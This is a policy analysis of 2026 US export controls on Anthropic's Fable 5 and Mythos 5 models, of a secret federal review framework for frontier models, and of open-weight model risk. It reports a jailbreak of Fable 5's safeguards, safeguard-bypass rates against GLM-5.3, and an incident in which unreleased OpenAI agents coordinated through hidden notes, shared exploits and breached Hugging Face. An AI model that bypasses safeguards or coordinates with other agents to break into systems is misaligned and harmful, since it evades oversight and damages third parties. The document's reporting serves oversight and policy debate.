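Commerce almost certainly withdrew the order rather than only amending it, though accounts differ. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer. The 26 June letter was the amendment, and four days later its list of approved organisations stopped having any legal effect under the licence requirement. S&P Global (2026) described a partial reversal in mid-July, and The National Law Review wrote that month that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions.

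Mythos stayed restricted because Anthropic had never planned to sell it to the public. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to bring back the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. It no longer needed a licence to do that, but it had good reason to ask first. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

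Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it also committed to detect and deal with security risks proactively. These promises are so broad that it is hard to say what would count as breaking one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic put the next version of Fable on general sale in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

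None of the letters appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Foreign customers had to rely on Anthropic's blog, leaked text and, at the end, Lutnick's post on X to learn whether they could lawfully use Fable on a given day in June.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

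Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use an item or obtain it through someone else. The provision is tied to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person. In an analysis published by Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

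A worldwide requirement makes more sense for an online service than for a machine tool, because an intelligence officer can open an account from almost anywhere, as the Chinese campaigns to distill Claude showed. But an officer who can pose as a Canadian could pose as an American too, so the same reasoning would also support restricting Americans, which the letter did not do.

### Access as an export

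The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exported anything when it answered a foreign customer's prompt. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights of models like these stay in the United States and only access to their capabilities crosses the border.

For years the Bureau had held that this kind of access was not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the Bureau's controls so long as the provider didn't hand over technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access. The bill is evidence that the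 Bureau does not already have that power, though a court might not give it much weight because it is not yet law.

Writing three days after the first letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separated three things that the government might be trying to control. Take an engineer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check some code:

- If the controlled item is the **weights**, Anthropic has exported nothing to her, because the file never left its servers. The control would still reach foreign employees who handle the weights.
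- If it is the model's **outputs**, the answer is an export only if it contains information necessary to develop or use some other controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
- If it is **access**, Anthropic needs a licence before she types anything.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face and fit the weights best. Controlling outputs would have required Commerce to identify the dangerous ones, but Lutnick's letter named the two models as a whole. To justify blocking all access, the government had to argue that Anthropic's screening could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

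Calling a model "technology" raises a further difficulty. In export law, the word means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify that item.

The regulations also exclude ordinary software's object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on deemed exports, which does not help the government's case. According to the essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, much as a rival can distill a model from its answers. If the risk of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is unclear why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one.

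The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. That seems a stretch for a service, since Fable's users never receive the software. But the government would have had trouble saying so. If letting people use a model releases the model to them, then opening it to the whole public looks a lot like publishing it. (Mythos 5 was never public, so the argument would not have helped there.)

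Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's authority (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It dropped the case once it regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so Commerce can make that claim again.

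### Bypassed safeguards and foreign spies

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Unnamed people cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* said that Amazon and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, were in contact with officials before the letter went out.

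David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort.

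In his letter, Lutnick raised a different concern, diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere, but did not explain why he thought it likely. The two concerns are related, because if Fable's screen fails, anyone with an ordinary account gets something closer to Mythos, and foreign intelligence services would be among those most interested.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release one, because nobody can yet make a model that resists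 every jailbreak.

Anthropic later said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said that all eight other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak", according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

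If the comparison is right, it is a strong answer to the specific finding, because keeping Chinese intelligence away from results that a Chinese model can already produce gains very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of revenue at stake. The tests also measured what the researchers got out of Fable 5, which may be less than a patient attacker could get with the same technique. An outsider would have more reason to check Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities than its list of matching models.

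Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. If a scale like this had been in place on 12 June, the two sides could have focused their disagreement on the finding's score.

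Accounts of what happened before the letter also differ. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports the administration's view that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. But the person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters said the government contacted the company that same Friday. If there was no earlier warning, Anthropic had only hours to consider a fix.

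Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address the jailbreak, whatever the truth about it. The letter's restriction would not have prevented an American criminal from using the same technique as a Russian officer. Americans lost access only because Anthropic decided to switch the models off for everyone.

### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic said the shutdown was total because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Reddie suggests that it may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order's effects visible to every customer. That may be true, but it is hard to see what else the company could safely have done in 90 minutes under threat of criminal penalties.

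The company was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a change that it said had real drawbacks for its relationship with them. The model had been public for less than four days when the letter came, so the retained data should have gone back to the first request.

Records of this kind show what an account asked for. Together with network addresses and payment details, they may also suggest where the person is. They reveal little about citizenship, because a German student in Boston with an American bank card looks the same in them as an American living there.

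Guessing from such clues would have left Anthropic at legal risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people in the United States use a model and 7% of them are foreign persons in the legal sense. A method that classified 95% of each group correctly, which is probably optimistic, would still let through 3,500 foreign persons, any one of whom could put the company in breach. It would also lock out 46,500 Americans and permanent residents.

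To enforce a nationality tier properly, a developer needs information that most online services never collect.

| What the developer must know | What would establish it | What ordinary records offer |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | An identity document matched to a live photograph | A name, an email address, a payment card |
| Whether the user is a US citizen, permanent resident or "protected individual" | A US passport, a green card or proof of asylum | Nothing reliable |
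| The user's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, if the rule varies by country | A current passport or residence permit | A rough location |
| Where a business customer is incorporated | A company registration | A billing address |
| Who sent each request | A login tied to one verified person | An API key that a whole company may share |

The June letter applied equally to all foreign persons, so the third row was unnecessary. A rule aimed only at China and Russia would have covered far fewer people but would have required more information about each of them.

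Checking a government identity card does not solve the problem either. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that a driver's licence doesn't show citizenship in most states. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* shows that Anthropic published its policy covering nationality data on 8 June, four days before the letter. The dates therefore don't support HSF Kramer's presumption that the order prompted the change. An Anthropic engineer also said that the identity checks had nothing to do with the Fable or Mythos rollout, and the new policy covered only consumer accounts.

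Business accounts are the harder case, since often only the customer knows who is using them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published in The National Law Review, Greenberg Traurig advised checking aliases, routing and fallback settings as well as logins. Some companies' software switches to the newest model automatically, so a customer could have sent foreign employees' requests to Fable 5 without deciding to use it.

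Commerce dealt with the problem in its second letter, on 26 June, by exempting the foreign employees of Anthropic and of organisations named in an annex. Anthropic then no longer needed to know users' nationalities, only which organisation held an account, and it already knew that for its Glasswing partners. The diffusion rule had similarly exempted the permanent staff of companies based in allied countries.

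The organisations now had to control who used the model. Lutnick's exemption covered "foreign national employees" and, in the text Axios quotes, did not mention contractors, although contractors had got into Mythos Preview in April. The list also excluded US allies. All the organisations on it were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the European Union, which Anthropic had offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation, had lost it within days.

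### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick with 12 questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The full letter is in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

Liccardo and his colleagues Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of those who prepared them. They asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether the company got a chance to fix the problem. They also wanted to know what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement or grant a licence, and who would decide.

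On equal treatment, they asked whether only Anthropic's models had the worrying capability, whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, and whether it had sent or planned to send similar letters to other developers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, came closest to giving a public answer in July, when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, he confirmed that the order had no interagency review. Kessler said none was required, because is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the process used for licence applications. This did not fully answer the members' question, which was about a separate interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies.

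Asked about Amazon's role, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether the Bureau had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He did not give a threshold or a test result.

His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have thought so and still judged the remaining risk too high, since even strong safeguards may not be enough for a very dangerous model. But if Lutnick relied on CAISI's assessment, Congress needed to see its findings more than any other document.

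OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic had found that it could match the results in the Amazon report. OpenAI did limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, but at the government's request and without a licence requirement. Commerce could have defended this difference in treatment by pointing to the model beneath Fable 5's safeguards, Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That argument rests on what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely, and the Amazon researchers had not shown that they could cause such a failure.

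Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. In the meantime, he said, companies knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.

### The safeguards that Commerce accepted

In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks", significant progress in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols and standards. He did not describe the safeguards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what steps Anthropic had taken to satisfy the government.

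The main safeguard was probably the list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, together with whatever Anthropic and the government had agreed about them. It cannot have been a better hacking screen, because Mythos 5 has none, and what had changed by then was mostly who could use the model. Lutnick kept the right to alter the list at any time but published no criteria for joining it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the classifier. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

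The 99% figure applies to one technique, not to new ones, which a capable intelligence service would presumably look for. Even with that technique, if exactly 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, 100 tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). In practice, repeated attempts should attract attention, and Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

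None of this is evidence about diversion, the risk that was the order's legal basis. A classifier test can show that a known method has stopped working, but not whether a foreign intelligence service used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. Anthropic could have investigated part of that question by searching all the requests from those days for the technique in the Amazon report. With 30-day retention, even the earliest should have stayed on file until 9 July, more than a week after Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic's description of the settlement doesn't mention such a search. A match would have identified the account used, but investigators would still have had to find out who was behind it.

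## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government their most capable hacking models before release. The order is public. Officials finished the detailed terms, usually called the framework, in early August, and the White House decided to share them only with the companies involved.

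### From classified test to trusted partners

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a secret test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary process for developers whose models might meet the test's threshold. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) led the work. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has experience both breaking into computers and defending them.

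Section 3 of the order describes roughly the following steps:

1. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
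3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The phrase "such a determination" leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director decides where the threshold lies, which models exceed it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the phrase to mean both.

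The 30-day period ends when partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If Heron's developer planned to give it to partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 July, the government could have it from 1 April. Thirty days is the maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch, and the order contains no instructions for handling an alarming finding just before the period ends.

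It also leaves open whether officials get a copy of the weights or only use the model through the developer's service. With a copy, they could run tests that the developer can't see, but somebody would have to guard a second set of weights.

Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, examine major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order added a threshold and put an intelligence agency, the NSA, in charge of it. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency has to maintain its test whether or not they cooperate. That is true of models on public sale, which the NSA can presumably use like anyone else, but the agency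 needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

The end of section 3 stops officials from reading that section as permission to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that the National Law Review describes. Officials keep whatever powers other laws give them, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. Lutnick's letter relied on export law, so it probably didn't breach the order, though it would have surprised a developer that had read only section 3.

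### The August framework, as people briefed on it describe it

At the start of August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings, and some of it was recalled from memory. The White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the final document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, although companies had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes.

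According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and one person summed up the government's message to industry as "you know what I mean".

This is a different test from the one in the order, which depends on cyber capability alone. The reported definition is broader in one respect, since a national security risk could include help with biological weapons. But it leaves out open-weight models, and it also seems to leave out closed models that are dangerous without being among the best. Say Heron crosses the classified threshold in June. By December a cheaper rival can hack equally well, but the leading models have moved on. The rival's model would meet the order's test and might fall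 outside the framework, though it could do all the damage that worried officials in June. (The framework may refer back to the classified test in a passage that nobody has described to a reporter.)

The people briefed said the 30-day review would involve high-security storage, limits on employees' access to the model, and detailed logs of who accesses it. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

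### Whom the logs watch

The logs are the part of the framework most relevant to proving that a limit on access held, but only about one sentence of information about them is public. Nobody has reported who keeps them, how long they are kept, or who may read them.

It isn't clear whose access they record. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's staff, who would have to limit their use of the model while officials examined it. That may be right, but the order sets requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and use for the government's access, so the employees could equally be government reviewers.

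| | If the logs cover government reviewers | If the logs cover the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|
| What they guard against | An official who leaks the model or uses it for another purpose | An employee who misuses the model or copies it before release |
| Who has most reason to read them | The developer | The government |
| When they would be weakest as evidence | If the reviewers' own agency keeps the only copy | If the developer keeps the only copy |

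The framework might require both. Any government copy would need careful monitoring. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

The reported wording leaves equally important details about the logs open. "Who" might mean a named person or an account that a whole team shares. The logs might record that someone opened the model, but not what they asked it or whether they copied the file. They might be tamper-evident, or an administrator might be able to edit them. The people briefed described the logs only in connection with the 30-day review. The logs might therefore miss an engineer who copied the weights a week before the review, or a partner's contractor who got in a month after it, as contractors had with Mythos Preview.

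### Ranking a model against a secret threshold

A developer could check a model against the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations with one multiplication, months before training ended. With a classified threshold, a developer can run its own hacking tests, but it doesn't know how closely they match the NSA's or what score meets the threshold, so it has to ask whether its model is covered.

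Companies that often ask whether their models are covered may learn a lot about where the threshold lies, because the order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". If a company's own tests scored Wren at 60 and Heron at 75, and the NSA found that only Heron was covered, the threshold probably corresponds to a score between 60 and 75. Findings on a few more models would narrow the range. A startup with its first powerful model has no earlier findings to compare.

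This supports the argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) that secrecy favours established companies. Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, and a person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room. Smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. So far the advantage is probably modest, because companies with less advanced systems seem to be outside the framework and so also avoid its burdens. The advantage would grow if large customers began asking for proof of a review.

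Outsiders can't check the ranking, so they can't tell whether the NSA missed a dangerous model or designated a harmless one. Nor does anyone have to tell them that a review took place, according to CBS News' September report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If Heron's developer launches it without mentioning a review, outsiders can't tell whether the developer skipped the process, submitted Heron and learned that it was below the threshold, or learned that it was above and launched it anyway after the 30 days.

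### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to comment on its decision to keep the framework secret, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so the argument for secrecy has to rest mostly on the nature of the tests.

Published test questions tend to end up in training data, after which a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. For a dangerous ability, the more likely problem is that a developer that knows the questions could train its model to fail them and avoid designation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, suggests in *Under the Radar* that the classified benchmarks could provide a threshold that developers can't game. A realistic hacking test might also contain attacks that work on systems still in use, and publishing it would give those attacks to the people the order is meant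 to stop. The threshold itself could also show an adversary what American defences struggle with.

A separate argument is that the rules need to change quickly. Scott Kupor, co-chair of the White House's AI task force, told Axios that regulating on the basis of "a static set of knowledge" would have unintended consequences (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). But he was arguing against rigid legislation, and an agency can publish flexible guidance and revise it a month later.

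These arguments seem strong for the test questions and reasonable for the threshold, the two parts the order classifies, but they are weak for the rest of the framework. An adversary gains almost nothing from learning which agency keeps the logs or how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner. The details of the security measures may be an exception, since a spy who knows which actions are logged might avoid them, but the White House could redact those details and publish the rest. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to release the framework, and so has the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

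### One agency, and partners without criteria

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no expert outside the process can catch a mistake. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the job so that the public can see and question its work.

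The NSA probably has as much hacking expertise as any part of the government, and the director has to consult several other officials. But those officials all work for the same president, and consulting them catches errors only if they can see and understand the test results.

The NSA may also have an interest in where the threshold is set. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review could give agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. An agency that wants early access to the best hacking tools has a reason to set the threshold low. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so, but there wouldn't be any, because the threshold is classified.

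The federation would leave the final decision with the government and add federally funded research centres as outside assessors.

Its other complaint is that there are no published criteria for trusted partners. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but a utility that officials and developers turn down has no way to find out why. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government was eligible. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other.

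Joint selection offers some protection against political choices because a developer could object to them, although one that fears export controls may not object strongly. Published criteria would be better. The federation proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, write criteria based on the function a partner performs. The criteria could also include the security requirements that Anthropic added for new Glasswing members in June. Publishing them would not reveal the classified threshold.

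### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use their newest models internally before outsiders know the models exist. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Before a release, a company adds safeguards and makes the model cheaper to run, while its staff typically have unrestricted access.

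The order's 30-day period is tied to a planned release to partners, so it may never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research. Developers can ask about models "under development", but the institute finds it unclear whether officials would test them at that point. Lutnick's June letter left a similar gap because it named two models but no successors. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without export controls.

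The August framework may have widened the gap by encouraging companies to submit models close to launch. Officials had a reason for this, since tests of an early version may reveal little about the finished product and its safeguards. But the weights are worth stealing even before the safeguards are finished. If staff use Heron for two months before partners get it, and the government takes its full 30 days, officials miss roughly the first month of that use.

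The institute wants companies to tell the government as soon as an internal model matches or beats their existing best on the classified benchmarks, whatever stage the model has reached. Officials could interpret the voluntary framework this way, or the president could require leading companies to give access. A third option is regular reporting, perhaps monthly, of benchmark scores, known vulnerabilities and the computing power devoted to internal use.

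Developers probably can't run the classified benchmarks themselves, so officials would have to test every promising version or rely on the companies to say which ones were promising. Monthly reports seem the easiest of the three to start with. They would restore something like the reporting duty that ended in January 2025, but the companies would again be writing the reports themselves.

The institute's evidence on insiders is weaker. It estimates that over half of researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that as many as half of all researchers may be unvetted Chinese nationals. Together, these estimates would leave almost no researchers from other foreign countries. The gap exists regardless, because an American employee can also misuse an undisclosed model.

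### Incidents before release

One of OpenAI's unreleased models was involved in a serious incident while the government was writing the framework. In early May, AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves had trouble with some security exercises. According to an account of an OpenAI presentation relayed by Nolan, the agents began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository, then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The episode led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

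Axios reported that the final framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before their release. A confidential process might exist. A White House official responded only that the administration was continuing to work with industry to implement the framework. Axios also reported that existing state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

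The omission affects access controls as well as safety. A log of who accesses a model could correctly list every authorised employee without recording what the model itself accessed. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders needed a record of the model's own access.

### Voluntary reviews, with export controls in the background

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. On 26 June OpenAI said it had previewed the model's capabilities for officials and, at their request, was releasing it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

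GPT-6 Astra was the next model reviewed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", and described the process as productive. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published the findings. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might have reached the company's Critical level, so the review took less than the 30 days allowed unless it began before that announcement.

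Curi's unnamed sources said that officials had also reviewed top models from Anthropic and Google by early October. They did not specify which models, but said the Commerce Department managed the reviews, although the order gives Commerce only a consultative role, through NIST. The NSA might still decide which models are covered while Commerce deals with the companies, but nobody has publicly explained how the work is divided. It is also unclear whether Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, were reviewed.

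The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that all this amounts to a licensing system, with the June export controls on Anthropic as a threat to everyone else. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The administration can point to section 3, which bars licensing, and to Altman's statement that he had a choice.

The critics seem mostly right about the incentives. A company can refuse a review without violating the order, but two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, Commerce had shown that it could stop sales to foreigners with 90 minutes' notice. Kessler made the connection explicit in a remark to Congress about the Bureau's "tools". For the few companies concerned, this is much like needing permission, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with a licence.

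There is less evidence about how officials use this leverage. OpenAI accepted a limited launch for 12 days. There is no public case of a developer refusing a review, or of officials blocking a model's release after one, so it is hard to tell how much pressure they would apply. If participation really is voluntary, a major developer could decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this would leave gaps in coverage.

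The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials would then at least have to explain to a judge why they had acted, which Lutnick never had to do.

### The autumn accord and the task force

At the end of September the administration added another voluntary arrangement when six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law that could rival traditional government oversight.

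On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company promised to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to check the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The announced controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is relevant to the Hugging Face incident. The milestones CNA lists do not cover weight security, access logs or publication of the August framework.

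The task force could still recommend changes to the reviews. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is expected to coordinate its work, and Kupor has suggested that it might divide AI regulation among several agencies. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force agreed at its first official meeting, on 15 October, to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to finish its work, or until 12 February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

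## Open-weight models: the part no tier has reached

The August framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and the January 2025 export rule excluded them too. The US government has therefore aimed its controls at models that developers already keep on their own servers. Meanwhile, anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that came close to Claude Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's hacking tests.

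### Why a published model stays published

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, without needing the company's help. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. Z.ai could not see their prompts or cut off their access by closing an account, and a criminal group could have run the model the same way.

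If officials had then decided that GLM-5.2 belonged in a stricter tier, they could have ordered Hugging Face to remove the file, and the site could perhaps have listed the accounts that had downloaded it. But it couldn't have listed the people who got a copy from one of those accounts, or traced every altered version uploaded under another name. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that by 2025 the site hosted more than two million public models and users were increasingly making their own variants. Nobody has a complete access log for a published model, so officials couldn't identify everyone who would have to give it up.

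People who have a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals, but with GLM-5.3 they hardly need to. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test on it.

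### The advice of 2024

NTIA considered what to do about open weights in 2024, when the best open models were much weaker. The *Policy Approaches* chapter of its report sets out three options. The government could restrict publication, for example by banning it for some kinds of model or making developers widen access in stages. It could monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond. Or it could leave open models alone, perhaps even subsidise them.

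Restriction might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone who wanted to make a weapon, and it would give rival countries less to build on. But it would also make it harder for outside researchers to examine models and could drive talent and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. Monitoring would avoid most of these problems, though it would require money, expertise and some intrusive disclosure by companies. A hands-off approach would burden developers least but leave officials less able to understand the risks.

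The agency recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models of the time or to rule out restrictions later.

The objection about other countries has become much stronger since then. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and an American ban on publication would not have applied to it. CAISI's tests are roughly the monitoring that NTIA had in mind, but CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't specify a score at which the government would respond.

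### How far behind the open models are

CAISI compares models with item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model completes the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

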